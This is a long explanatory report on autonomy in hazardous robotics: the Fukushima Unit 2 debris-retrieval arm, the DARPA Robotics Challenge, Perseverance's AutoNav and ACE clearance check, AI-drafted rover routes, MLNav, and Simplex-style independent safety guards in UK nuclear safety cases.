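| Platform opening, arm at the bottom | 40 mm | 86 mm |
| Control-rod exchange machine, arm at the bottom | 50 mm | 118 mm |
| Middle frame, arm at the bottom | 240 mm | 0 mm |

In the last case the model showed the arm touching a frame that was 24 centimetres away. The operators saw the gap in the camera picture and carried on. They did the same at the two other places where the model showed almost no room. The more dangerous errors are in the fifth and sixth rows, where the model showed about twice as much room as there was.

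A cautious autonomous planner relying only on this model would reject any gap that appeared smaller than 68 millimetres, the model's worst overestimate. It would have rejected three of the seven positions, including one that actually had 24 centimetres to spare, and the arm would never have reached the bottom. A smaller margin would have let the arm through but would not have protected it from errors like those in the fifth and sixth rows. A planner that could also interpret the camera pictures might do as well as the operators did, but someone would have to show that it could do so with water and radiation specks obscuring the pictures. IRID intends to reduce the model's errors and to use the same combination of model and cameras in the reactor.

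### Getting it out again

Akira Ono, the head of TEPCO's decommissioning company, said in The Japan News' *Fukushima N-Plant Debris Retrieval Robot to Be Deployed* (2026) that TEPCO had anticipated "operational failures" and prepared for them. The crew monitors the current and resistance of the robot arm's motors for signs of wear and plans to withdraw the arm for checks before anything breaks. Whenever the arm has to stay inside the containment, the crew leaves it straight so that it will be easier to pull out.

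The recovery method depends on which motor breaks. If it is the one driving the carriage that moves the whole arm in and out, the manipulator can fit a power tool to the end of the motor and turn the shaft. If a joint fails, the crew can free it and fold the arm back into the enclosure, using the working motors and pulling with the manipulator. Four of these seven joints have a clutch that operators can release remotely, and the manipulator has to release the other three. IRID successfully rehearsed both methods, using a failed fourth joint as the example.

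In tests, operators also brought the arm back to the enclosure with all its cameras off, using only the program and the virtual model. They expect to need new cameras during the work because the replacement camera model tolerates less radiation than the most exposed positions are expected to receive. METI (2025) reported irradiation tests up to about 60,000 grays and a plan to use the manipulator to replace the cameras as their pictures get worse.

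Some failures would end the investigation. If the tip of the arm stuck, the crew would cut it off and recover the rest. If both the arm and the manipulator failed, TEPCO would consider cutting the arm away, which it expects to take a long time.

These preparations also cover human error. Because of what happened with the telescopic device, crews practised installing the arm in a replica of the workplace. IRID also added a relief valve to the enclosure in case an operator lowered the pressure enough to damage it.

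On the first day, 2 October, the crew opened the valve, inserted the arm at 10 a.m. and pushed it in about 1.2 metres, far enough to wash away deposits with high-pressure water. They closed the valve soon after 1 p.m., according to Jiji Press' *福島第１原発２号機を調査＝ロボットアーム、格納容器内に*. TEPCO expected clearing and measuring to take three to four months, until January or February 2027. Debris collection is due to follow, and the whole operation should take about half a year.

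### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

After Fukushima, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set up a competition to find out whether robots could do more of the emergency work that people had been unable to do there. In the finals, in California in June 2015, 23 teams each had an hour to get a robot through eight tasks: drive a vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. The robots had no safety ropes or power cables.

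DARPA deliberately made communication difficult. Once a robot was indoors, its main data link cut out for up to 30 seconds at a time, leaving only a permanent link of 9,600 bits per second. A 100-kilobyte picture would take about 83 seconds to send over that link. Operators couldn't keep a two-legged robot upright through such a slow connection, so the robots had to balance and carry out short movements themselves while the operators chose what to do next.

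Three teams completed all eight tasks. The winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, took just under 45 minutes. Its robot could kneel and roll on wheels, which avoided much of the risk of walking. Many other robots fell, some during tasks as simple as opening a door.

Christopher Atkeson of Carnegie Mellon University, who took part, and colleagues from several teams later collected the teams' own accounts. The teams repeatedly cited operator error as a cause of failure. People under time pressure skipped steps or gave the wrong command, and the robots' software seldom caught the mistake. Atkeson and colleagues concluded that improving how people and robots work together would be the most cost-effective way to improve performance.

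This finding weakens any argument for remote control that assumes the operator is the reliable part of the system. It doesn't transfer directly to Fukushima, because the competitors were using research prototypes under a time limit, while the crew of the Unit 2 arm has practised for years and can stop to discuss a problem. It also doesn't show that a robot with more authority would have done better. A check that blocks unsafe commands, such as one to walk before the robot has both feet on the ground, can prevent an operator's mistake while leaving the operator in charge.

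### Robots that work unattended

The clearest example of unattended work on a nuclear site comes from the Joint European Torus (JET), a large fusion experiment in Oxfordshire that has shut down. In a trial reported in 2024, the UK Atomic Energy Authority had Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, inspect the facility for 35 days. Software from the Oxford Robotics Institute planned its routes and scheduled its rounds. Twice a day the robot walked through the building, avoiding obstacles and people, took sensor readings, and returned to its dock to recharge.

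Two rounds a day for 35 days makes 70 rounds. Even if the robot completed all of them without help, it might still need rescuing about once every 24 rounds. If each round has the same chance *p* of failure, independently of the others, the chance of 70 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^70, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 4.2 per cent. That failure rate might be acceptable at JET, where someone can walk over and pick up the robot, but it would not be in Unit 2.

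People at JET also used robots inside the reactor vessel, but under remote control. Luckcuck (2019), in *Workshop Report*, describes MASCOT, a pair of arms that copied an operator's movements and let the operator feel some of the forces on the grippers. It did almost nothing by itself except return to its starting position. One reason for caution was that heat and forces from the hot gas could warp the inside of the vessel, so a robot working from an old map might plan a path into a wall.

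When Luckcuck wrote, Sellafield, a large nuclear site in north-west England, was developing a more independent robot that would cut contaminated waste into pieces with a laser and put them in a drum without direct operator intervention. The system scans an object, clamps it to a rotating table and works out where to cut. An operator can step through the plan or let it run from start to finish. A similar robot at Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory lets the operator choose where each cut starts and ends, plans the path between those points and can show a simulated run first. Nobody is allowed in the room while either robot works, and devices separate from the planning software keep the laser from cutting in the wrong place.

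The robots on these sites work alone in places that people have prepared. Sellafield's engineers chose the room, the table and the lighting for the laser cutter. The walking robot at JET had a map of a building with ordinary floors. A robot entering a wrecked reactor often has to find out what is there, so the conditions that make unattended work manageable don't yet exist.

### The operators' case for remote control

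At Fukushima, the robot's movements are often a small part of the job, so autonomy may save little time, although speed is usually the first argument for it. Since June 2026, TEPCO has been removing fuel assemblies from the storage pool at Unit 2 with remotely controlled cranes. These assemblies did not melt, but radiation around the pool is high. Jiji Press' *２号機燃料取り出し「順調」＝廃炉の作業員ら* reported that the crew positions the crane to within a few millimetres and takes less than an hour per assembly. The crew had moved 126 of the 615 assemblies by 19 October, when it paused to inspect the equipment and make room in the receiving pool.

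Each assembly took less than an hour to move, so handling the 126 assemblies took less than 126 hours, or about five days, of an operation that had lasted some four months. A robot that moved them instantly would hardly have shortened the operation. *Fuel Removal at Fukushima Reactor Going Smoothly* (2026) reports that the workers attributed their progress to thorough preparation, including repeated practice with dummy assemblies of almost the same shape and weight. Such practice is possible because the crew knows beforehand exactly what the crane will do.

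The Unit 2 arm benefits from the same predictability. TEPCO can test each programmed movement in a mock-up and repeat it in the reactor. An autonomous planner might find a better path, but it could be one that nobody had rehearsed, so its first test would be inside the containment. The arm can also stay still while people decide what to do. When it takes an hour to extend, examining a doubtful gap for another ten minutes adds little delay, while a collision could end the project.

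Participants in Luckcuck's workshop, who included nuclear companies and ONR staff, pointed out that a broken robot can bring people back into the danger it was meant to spare them, perhaps after making that danger worse. At the time, most nuclear operators made no safety claims for software. They assumed it would fail and relied on physical barriers and hard-wired devices. An operator who expects software to fail has little reason to give it more authority, however well it performs in a demonstration, because a demonstration covers only some of the ways it might behave.

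The strongest reply is that human operators also make mistakes. The workshop participants noted that a remote operator can give a wrong instruction, and that a robot arm is strong enough to break a containment designed around human strength. They thought a fully autonomous system should make fewer errors than a person because it doesn't tire or depart from the procedure, provided that engineers had described the task correctly and built the system to match. Engineers could plausibly meet that condition for cutting waste at Sellafield, but it is much harder to meet in Unit 2, where nobody can fully describe the task until the arm has finished its scan.

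Some of the resistance may have had little to do with the technology. Luckcuck records beliefs that operators did not want autonomy and that ONR would be reluctant to permit it, and says this apparent stand-off had held back even partly autonomous systems. One suggestion was to begin with software that only recommends actions, so that people could compare its choices with their own for some time before letting it act.

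The case for remote control also gets weaker as the amount of work grows. Careful rehearsal suits an arm that will collect a few grams, but it may be too slow for full-scale removal. The Japanese government and TEPCO have started to plan for that stage. 김 (2026), in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*, citing the newspaper Nikkei, reported in August that they intended to form a consortium by the end of the year on using AI-controlled robots at the site, with manufacturers, universities and AI start-ups expected to join. METI planned to budget about 400 billion yen for related work. The robots under consideration include drones to survey the buildings, robots to collect data, and arms to cut and remove pipes. British engineers have already given robots similar surveying and cutting work at JET and Sellafield, but nothing close to picking up melted fuel from under a broken pressure vessel. One of the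 first things an autonomous robot would need to attempt that is the scan that the arm is due to make in Unit 2.

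## How the Perseverance rover drives itself within limits set on Earth

Perseverance maps the ground about once a metre as it drives and chooses its own path, which no robot has yet had to do under a damaged reactor. People on Earth choose its destination and what it must avoid. They normally have at most one chance to send commands each sol, or Martian day, so they must make these decisions before the rover moves.

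### What people decide beforehand

JPL's rover planners, the engineers who command the drives, begin by sketching a route on a three-dimensional model of the ground. Software builds this model from the rover's pictures and images from orbit (Verma, Hartman and colleagues, 2022, *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations*). The planners set a goal and, on longer drives, a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. They may direct the first stretch themselves, over ground they can see well, and leave the rest to AutoNav, the rover's autonomous navigation software. They then simulate the drive and check the commands, which can be thousands of lines long.

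AutoNav assesses the ground by its shape. It can detect a large rock or a steep slope but not sand, according to NASA, so the planners look for sand in the pictures and draw keep-out zones around it. AutoNav will treat any sand they miss as ordinary ground. The planners can also draw keep-in zones, which the rover must not leave.

The planners also set limits that stop the drive. One is on tilt, and another is on slip, the share of the wheels' rolling that doesn't move the rover along:

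slip = 1 − (distance travelled ÷ distance the wheels rolled)

If the wheels roll 1 metre and the rover advances 40 centimetres, the slip is 60 per cent. The rover measures the distance it has travelled by visual odometry, which tracks features on the ground between camera images taken about a metre apart. Nothing else on board can measure this kind of slip, so the slip limit takes effect only when the rover has compared a new pair of images. The comparison can fail on featureless ground, which also stops the drive. Most AutoNav drives end at a time limit, which the software records as a fault even though the rover has only used up its allotted time.

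### One step of a drive

McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues (2020), in *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation*, describe the cycle that AutoNav repeats until the rover reaches its goal or has to stop:

1. The rover photographs the ground ahead with a pair of cameras.
2. A second computer compares the two pictures to measure the distance to points on the ground. It also compares them with the previous pair to work out how far the rover has moved.
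3. The main computer adds the measurements to a height map of the ground around the rover.
4. AutoNav ranks a list of possible paths by how soon each would get the rover to its goal, with a penalty for rough ground.
5. Starting at the top of the list, it checks whether the rover could follow each path safely, and chooses one.
6. It checks the next movement again, using the latest estimate of the rover's position, and the rover drives about a metre.

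The rover can't steer while it is rolling, so each path consists of turns on the spot and arcs of fixed curvature. In *MLNav*, Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues (2022) simulated AutoNav with a choice of 14 initial turns, then 11 arcs of 3 metres, then 11 more, which makes 1,694 paths (14 × 11 × 11), each about 6 metres long. AutoNav checks each path at 24 points, 25 centimetres apart, and each check takes about 12 milliseconds on a processor like the rover's. Checking every path from scratch would take about eight minutes, while the rover drives a metre in about 24 seconds at its top speed of 4.2 centimetres a second.

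This is why AutoNav ranks the paths before checking them. It stops checking once it has found at least one safe path and made a minimum number of checks. In the simulations, the minimum was 275, enough for about eleven paths. It then takes the best safe path it has found, though a better one may lie further down the list. If all the paths near the top fail, it keeps looking, and the rover may have to stop and wait. If it finds no safe path, the drive ends.

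Perseverance does most of this work while driving. The older Curiosity rover has to stop to take and process its pictures, so its average speed falls from about 103 metres an hour to 11 when it uses both visual odometry and hazard avoidance. Perseverance averages about 93 metres an hour with both.

Because AutoNav plans while the rover is moving, it works from slightly old information. While the rover drives one step, AutoNav plans the next from where it expects the rover to end up, using a map whose newest pictures date from the start of the step before. If the wheels slip, the rover ends up somewhere else. McHenry and colleagues call making the software robust to such errors one of the hardest parts of its development. The second check just before each movement partly serves to catch them.

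### The clearance check

The safety check is a program called Approximate Clearance Evaluation, or ACE, which calculates the worst position the rover could be in on uneven ground. Predicting exactly how six wheels on a jointed suspension will settle there takes repeated trial calculations that are too slow for the rover's computer. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu, Matheron and colleagues, 2018) explains how ACE works.

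Earlier rovers used simpler software, which treated the rover as a disc wide enough to cover it whichever way it faced, and kept the whole disc clear of hazards. This was safe, but the rover couldn't straddle a rock that would easily fit between its wheels. The software often failed to find a path when rocks covered 10 per cent of the ground, and in parts of Jezero Crater they cover 15 to 20 per cent.

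ACE draws a box around each wheel that contains all the ground the wheel might touch, and finds the lowest and highest points in the box. On each side of the rover, the front wheel is on an arm called the rocker, and the middle and rear wheels are on a smaller arm, the bogie, which pivots on the rocker. Each of these three wheels can be at its lowest or highest point, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 extreme combinations. Raising a wheel always moves a given part of the suspension in the same direction, so any wheel heights in between keep the suspension within these extremes.

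ACE accepts a position only if the worst values pass four tests:

- The clearance under the rover's belly is above a minimum.
- The body's tilt is below a maximum.
- The suspension angles are within their safe ranges.
- The gap between the lowest and highest points in each wheel's box is below a maximum, so that no wheel can drop too far.

A simplified example shows how this works. Imagine the rover from the side, so that only forward and backward tilt matters, and suppose that the map gives these heights (all the figures are invented):

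| Wheel | Lowest ground in its box | Highest ground in its box |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 0 cm | 20 cm, on top of a rock |
| Middle | 0 cm | 4 cm |
| Rear | −4 cm, in a dip | 0 cm |

Suppose the bogie's pivot is midway between the middle and rear wheels, and the body is attached midway between the front wheel and that pivot. The body then rises or falls by half the front wheel's height plus a quarter of the height of each of the other two. The lowest it can go is 0/2 + 0/4 − 4/4 = −1 centimetre. If the belly is 60 centimetres above flat ground, its centre could be as low as 59 centimetres.

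The body can also tilt. With the front wheel on the rock at 20 centimetres and the bogie's pivot at its lowest, (0 − 4)/2 = −2 centimetres, the wheel is 22 centimetres higher than the pivot. If they are 200 centimetres apart, the sine of the tilt is 22/200 = 0.11, so the tilt is about 6.3 degrees. One end of the belly, 80 centimetres from its centre, would then be 80 × 0.11 = 8.8 centimetres lower than the centre. In the worst case, the lowest part of the belly is about 50 centimetres up.

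If the minimum clearance is 20 centimetres and the position passes the other tests, ACE would accept a rock 25 centimetres high under the belly but reject one of 35 centimetres. The rejection might be unnecessary, because if the front wheel missed the rock in its box and all the wheels stayed at zero height, the belly would be level and would clear the taller rock by 25 centimetres. The worst case in the example can't happen, because it has the front wheel on the ground in one calculation and on the rock in the other. ACE combines worst cases in much the same way, which keeps the calculation short and makes it err by rejecting safe positions.

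Otsu and colleagues allow ACE to reject some safe paths but never to accept an unsafe one, because nobody can repair a rover on Mars. In simulations with a perfect map, the rover's true position always stayed within ACE's bounds. The bounds were sometimes loose. At one point, ACE's upper bound on the rover's pitch was 10 degrees when the actual pitch was about 1 degree. This typically happens when a wheel's box contains a large rock that the wheel misses.

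However, the guarantee depends on the map's accuracy. When Otsu and colleagues tested ACE on two real rovers, noise in the camera measurements occasionally made the bounds wrong. The guarantee also covers only the shape of the ground, unless engineers widen the bounds to allow for wheel slip or sinking. A path over smooth, soft sand could pass all four tests, so the rover still needs the planners' keep-out zones and the slip limit.

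### Testing AutoNav and relaxing its limits

JPL gave Perseverance this authority in stages. People directed all the driving for the first 50 sols. The engineers then ran nine trials, which Verma and colleagues described in 2022. In the first trials of visual odometry and mapping, the rover calculated the results but didn't act on them. When the engineers first tested whether the rover would stop for hazards, they set the hazard height so low that it would stop for small, harmless rocks. The first AutoNav drive was over ground with no hazards. For AutoNav's final trial, on sol 122, the planners put the goal about 30 metres away, behind a large rock. They also tightened the suspension limits so that the rover would stop at once if its front wheels began to climb the rock.

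AutoNav's limits were strict at first. It could not plan a path with a tilt of more than 16 degrees, a limit engineers had based on a test rover's worst performance on pure sand dunes. Maimone, Verma and colleagues report in *Roving on the Edge* that this was enough for nearly all the driving on the crater floor. But for two months, from March to May 2024, people had to guide the rover because the ground was too steep or rocky for AutoNav to be useful.

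The team responded with 14 changes to the driving software, which Perseverance began to use in August 2025. *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026) reports that, after thousands of simulations, the engineers have now raised the tilt limit to 24 degrees and reduced the required clearance under the rover's belly to 20 centimetres.

A limit suited to loose sand rules out many firm slopes that the rover could climb, but a higher limit allows it to try slopes where it may slip badly. In one sandy area with slopes of about 20 degrees, slip exceeded 94 per cent, so the rover gained less than 6 centimetres for every metre its wheels rolled, and the scientists decided to go elsewhere. The team has given the rover tables of expected slip, which allow AutoNav to keep driving on some slopes where slip exceeds 50 per cent. The right limit therefore depends on the kind of ground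 as well as its steepness, and people still have to judge much of that from pictures.

JPL couldn't test all of the new software before installing it, because the rover's full-size twin on Earth couldn't drive for months. JPL had removed motors from the twin to find out how long the motors would last. The engineers decided to install the update on schedule anyway. They tested the changes they couldn't switch off, and kept the other new driving features disabled until they could test those too.

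### Drive modes and distances

The planners can choose among four modes for each stretch of a drive. The distances in the table come from Maimone and colleagues and run to sol 1710 (11 December 2025).

| Mode | What the rover does | Distance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVOID_ALL | Maps the ground and finds its own way round hazards and keep-out zones | 31,857 m | 75.28% |
| GUARDED | Follows the planners' path, but stops if its map shows a hazard ahead | 257 m | 0.61% |
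| UNGUARDED | Follows the planners' path without judging the ground ahead | 9,911 m | 23.42% |
| AVOID_KOZ | Steers round keep-out zones, but does not judge the ground | 0 m | 0% |

Maimone and colleagues also write that Perseverance has done over 90 per cent of its driving autonomously, although only the AVOID_ALL mode, which accounts for 75 per cent, lets the rover choose a path round hazards. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) includes two other kinds of driving in the higher figure. Up to sol 1265, AVOID_ALL made up 75.08 per cent of the distance, GUARDED 0.61 per cent, and UNGUARDED with mapping switched on 15.31 per cent, or 91 per cent in all.

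In UNGUARDED driving with mapping, the rover builds a map but doesn't use it to decide anything. It follows the path that people sent, which is automation. The 2026 table doesn't show how much of the UNGUARDED distance involved mapping, but it would have to be about 14 per cent of the total to bring the figure to 90 per cent. The 75 per cent figure is better for judging how much a machine can decide for itself. Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* still gives the higher figure, reporting that the rover relied on AutoNav for about 90 per cent of its distance.

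Even 75 per cent is far more than earlier rovers managed. Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity each used hazard avoidance for less than 10 per cent of their driving, largely because it slowed them down. Perseverance has averaged 93 metres an hour in AVOID_ALL and 82 in UNGUARDED, so planners lose little time by using AutoNav. These speeds don't prove that AutoNav is faster than a human planner, because people tend to take over where the ground is difficult.

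Perseverance made its record drive of 411.7 metres on 19 June 2025, beating the previous record of 347.7 metres from April 2023. It covered 403 metres of the drive in AVOID_ALL mode. The team helped by having the rover start as soon as its motors were warm enough, and by allowing for the slope of the ground so that it could drive late into the day without the Sun shining into its cameras.

By 11 October 2026, Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometres in total. That day it passed Opportunity's record of 45.16 kilometres for the greatest distance driven on another world, according to JPL's *Perseverance Navcam Image Marks Record Drive*. JPL designed Perseverance to drive 20 kilometres, but has since tested the motors on Earth to the equivalent of 150 kilometres to support a new target of 100.

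This total is measured differently from the distances in the table. Maimone and colleagues give 42.3 kilometres of commanded driving by 11 December 2025, while IFLScience's *Perseverance Has Completed a Marathon on Mars* gives 39.96 kilometres for the same date. According to JPL's *NASA’s HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars* (2026), the rover reached marathon distance, 42.195 kilometres, only in June 2026. The commanded distance is probably higher because it includes distance the rover lost to slip.

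### The routes that Claude planned

AutoNav looks for hazards up to 15 metres ahead, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*. It can find a way round a rock but cannot tell whether the ground beyond leads into a boulder field. The waypoints account for this more distant terrain, and before December 2025 people always chose them.

Before Claude planned the two drives, JPL's engineers gave it data and lessons from years of driving the rover. Claude then used pictures from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera orbiting Mars, and slope data from elevation maps to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. According to Anthropic, Claude joined ten-metre segments into a route, reviewed its draft and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a programming language engineers had developed for earlier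 Mars rovers.

The engineers ran these commands through JPL's digital twin, a detailed simulation of Perseverance that they use to test every day's commands. They checked more than 500,000 variables to confirm that the commands would work with the rover's software, predict where the rover would end up and look for hazards on the way. Such a simulation can catch many mistakes in a plan, but it can't reveal a hazard missing from its model of the ground.

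The drivers made one of their small changes at a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides, where they divided the route more finely than Claude had. The ripples were clearer in the ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

NASA JPL announced that the AI had created the route "without the input of human route planners" and had used the same imagery and data that they use. Both statements need qualifying because the drivers adjusted the route at the corridor using the extra pictures.

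The two drives show that an AI model can draft a usable route from orbital data, at least when experienced drivers check it. AutoNav steered between the waypoints as usual, so the drives are not evidence of greater autonomy on board. The rover's safe arrival also doesn't show that the route was free of mistakes, because AutoNav could have steered around a rock that Claude had missed.

Two successes are also weak evidence of how often such plans would fail. A method that failed half the time would still succeed twice in a row one time in four. The engineers estimate that using Claude would halve the time it takes to plan a route, but they have not published a comparison. In a better test, Claude and human planners would prepare the same drives separately, and reviewers who didn't know who had made each plan would count the corrections it needed.

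Neither JPL nor Anthropic appears to have announced another AI-planned drive since. In October 2026, Verma wrote that the team was still exploring the use of generative AI to propose ways of steering AutoNav along the many legs of a long route. This would help more now than in 2025, because Perseverance can use a commercial processor to find its own position on an orbital map, which lets it drive further between human checks.

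### Learned ranking with a conventional check

A learned program could also help on the rover itself. AutoNav's ranking favours quick, smooth paths, but these may fail ACE's safety check, so on rocky ground AutoNav can waste time checking one failing path after another. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) proposed using machine learning to improve the ranking while leaving the safety check to ACE.

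Daftry and colleagues developed this idea into a system called MLNav. They trained a neural network to look at a height map and estimate, for each point and each of eight directions the rover might face, the probability of a collision. They produced the training examples by running ACE on simulated ground. MLNav ranks each path by a combined cost:

cost = *α* × (time to the goal, with a penalty for rough ground) + *β* × (estimated risk of collision)

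The weights *α* and *β* set how much each part counts. ACE then checks the paths in order of cost, and the rover can follow only a path that ACE accepts.

This arrangement prevents the neural network's ranking mistakes from sending the rover down a path that ACE would reject. If the network ranks an unsafe path at the top, ACE rejects it and the rover loses a little time. If the network ranks the only safe path near the bottom, the rover may take longer to find it or stop searching before it does.

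The network would not be good enough to replace ACE. It was 95.1 per cent accurate on maps it had not trained on. If its errors were independent, it would get all 24 positions on a six-metre path right only about 30 per cent of the time (0.951^24 ≈ 0.30). Errors probably cluster on neighbouring positions, so the true figure may be higher, but it would still be well below 100 per cent.

Daftry and colleagues compared MLNav with the rover's existing software on 1,500 simulated terrains. These are the results for the harder ones, which had steeper slopes or more rocks:

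| Measure | Existing software | MLNav |
|---|---|---|
| Drives that reached the goal | 69.9% | 72.5% |
| Extra distance compared with a straight line | 25.4% | 20.4% |
| Average ACE checks per planning cycle | 377 | 283 |
| Planning cycles that needed more than 275 checks | 20% | 7.1% |

On easier ground, the existing software always reached the goal and MLNav did so 99.5 per cent of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Drives failed because the rover ran out of time or found no path, never because it broke a safety limit.

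MLNav mainly saved computing time, which AutoNav could use to consider more paths. When the researchers let MLNav choose from a more varied set of paths and stop at the first safe one, it reached the goal on 78.8 per cent of the harder terrains.

They also tested MLNav on ground they reconstructed from two of Perseverance's drives. The average number of checks fell from 284 to 43 on one and from 271 to 28 on the other, which they describe as a tenfold reduction. But MLNav could stop at the first safe path in these tests, while the existing software appears to have kept its usual minimum of 275 checks. On easy simulated ground, where both could stop at the first safe path, the number fell only from 74 to 39. The better ranking therefore seems to have saved about half the checks, with the rest of the apparent gain coming from dropping the minimum.

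Perseverance's processor is also a practical obstacle. The network took only 125 milliseconds to assess a map, but it ran on a much newer processor than the one that plans the rover's drives. MLNav does not seem to have driven the rover on Mars since these tests in 2022. Maimone and colleagues don't mention it in their account of the 2025 software update.

If engineers installed the network, ACE's veto would protect the rover only from hazards that ACE can detect. A network trained to find paths ACE will accept may rank smooth sand as highly as smooth rock. The existing ranking has a similar weakness, because it penalises rough ground. But a new ranking could send the rover over different kinds of ground, so the rover's past record of safe driving would not automatically apply.

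ACE also runs on the same computer and uses the same height map as the software that ranks the paths. If the cameras miss a rock, the ranking software will rate the path over it as fast, and ACE will classify it as clear.

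## Independent guards that limit what the robot can do

A guard is a device or program, separate from the robot's main control system, that carries out a safety function. Perseverance's clearance check isn't a guard, because it shares a computer and a map with the planner whose paths it checks. Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, expect a guard to be diverse, independent and segregated from the robot's controls, sensors and motors. A diverse guard works in a different way from those systems, so one design mistake is unlikely to affect both. An independent guard isn't disabled when the control system fails, and a segregated guard is physically or electrically apart from the systems it guards against.

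### How guards differ from other protections

Engineers can put a limit inside the planner, as JPL did with AutoNav's maximum tilt, so that the planner can look for a path within it. But if an error makes the planner misjudge the tilt, the robot can exceed the limit without the planner detecting it. A guard with its own tilt sensor would still cut the power.

An emergency stop often has its own wiring, but it works only if someone is watching, recognises the danger and presses it in time. The signal delay prevents anyone on Earth from doing this for a rover on Mars. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, calls for designs that minimise the need for people to act at short notice.

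A physical barrier, such as the wall of a storage pond, doesn't have to detect anything or switch anything off, so it keeps working when the robot's electronics fail. A strong enough robot can still break it. Barriers are usually part of the building, so the robot's designers can do more to prevent an accident than to contain one.

Some robots may not need a guard. The research hub Robotics and AI in Nuclear (RAIN, 2022) suggested that engineers might show that a robot's greatest possible collision energy, ½*mv*², could not damage the pond, and that damage to the pond's contents would not matter for safety. For example, a 40-kilogram robot drifting at 0.2 metres per second carries 0.8 joules, about as much as an apple that has fallen 80 centimetres. If the pond and everything in it can withstand that, a collision guard adds little except more parts that can fail.

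### A simple controller behind a complex one

Many guards follow the Simplex architecture, a design from the 1990s. A complex controller, which may include software that nobody can fully verify, normally runs the machine. A simpler safety controller, which engineers prove in advance will keep the machine safe, stands by. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to the safety controller when necessary. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. Simplex is one form of runtime assurance, which means checking a system while it operates as well as beforehand.

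The switch between the controllers is the hardest part to design. A robot 10 centimetres from a wall and moving towards it at 1 metre per second hasn't hit anything, but it may be too late to stop it from crashing. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, in which the machine is within its safety limits, from recoverable ones, in which the safety controller can also keep it within those limits. The decision module has to switch to the safety controller while the state is still recoverable.

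*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one way to time the switch. The decision module works out what could happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the safety controller then took over. If the result could be an accident, the module switches to the safety controller immediately.

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at 1 metre per second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and has a decision module that checks ten times a second. It needs 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 metres, or 25 centimetres, to stop. But the complex controller might speed up before the next check. If the robot accelerates at its maximum of 1 metre per second squared, it will cover 10.5 centimetres in that time, reach 1.1 metres per second and then need about 30 centimetres to stop. The decision module therefore has to switch to the safety controller when the wall is about 41 centimetres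 away. This margin protects the robot, but it also means the safety controller will sometimes interrupt a complex controller that was about to brake anyway.

The need for a proof in advance rules out many backup controllers that work well in practice. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace this proof. A related approach in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) stores the most recent safe course so that the machine can return to it. Mehmood and colleagues tested their method on groups of simulated F-16 aircraft steered by neural networks. The networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. Such a proof depends on an accurate model of how the machine moves, which is easier to get for an aircraft in clear air than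 for a rover in sand.

Simplex also lets engineers replace the complex controller without proving the new one safe, as long as the safety controller still suits the machine. But it protects only against faults in the complex controller, so the guarantee no longer holds if the safety controller or the decision module doesn't run correctly.

### Two designs for a robot in a storage pond

Anderson and Dennis wrote a trial safety case for an imaginary robot that surveys a nuclear storage pond, where spent reactor fuel sits under more than 10 metres of water. ONR and Sellafield Ltd commented on the safety case. The robot navigates with a learned image classifier, which might fail to recognise an obstacle. Anderson and Dennis assumed the worst result of a collision would be a dose of less than 2 millisieverts, about what a worker would receive in half an hour with the fibrescope team at Unit 2.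 They then worked out two ways to prevent a collision.

Their simpler design uses no software and surrounds the robot with whiskers. When a whisker touches something, it trips a small switch, which opens a relay and cuts the power to the propellers. This works only if the robot is slow enough to stop in time, so *The guard is simple*, part of the full safety case that Anderson published online, adds a speed limiter that also works without software. A magnet on the propeller shaft passes a sensor as it turns, and a counter cuts the power if the pulses come too fast.

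According to another part of the case, *Design and implementation of the Collision Avoidance guard is adequate*, the whiskers must keep the energy of the worst impact below the level that would do harm, with a margin, but they don't have to prevent every touch. The guard is slightly less independent because it shares a power supply with the control system. Losing that supply is harmless because it also stops the propellers, but a voltage surge might damage both systems at once.

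Engineers can make strong claims for the whiskers because little can go wrong with them. They can estimate the guard's failure rate from those of its switches and relays, and they can test every combination of switch positions. Eight switches would have only 2⁸ = 256 combinations, whereas nobody can test every picture a camera might take. According to the online safety case, tests have covered 100 per cent of the guard's functions, but the robot doesn't exist, so this only illustrates what a real case would have to show.

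Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that operators could use the whiskers now. Existing engineering standards cover such parts, and the argument for safety hardly depends on the AI. The robot's navigation only has to be good enough to avoid constant use of the guard, which would wear out its parts and tempt operators to ignore it or switch it off. However, the guard can only stop the robot, even when steering a little to the left would have let it carry on.

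The other design steers the robot away before it touches anything. The image classifier and a separate ultrasound or laser collision sensor check for obstacles. A rule-based controller chooses what to do, such as turning or reversing, and conventional software drives the propellers. If the robot doesn't respond in time, a timer starts the same complete stop that the whiskers trigger.

| | Whiskers | Rule-based controller |
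|---|---|---|
| Detection | Contact | Image classifier and collision sensor |
| Response | Cuts propeller power | Steers away, or cuts power if it is too late |
| Software | None | In detection, decision and steering |
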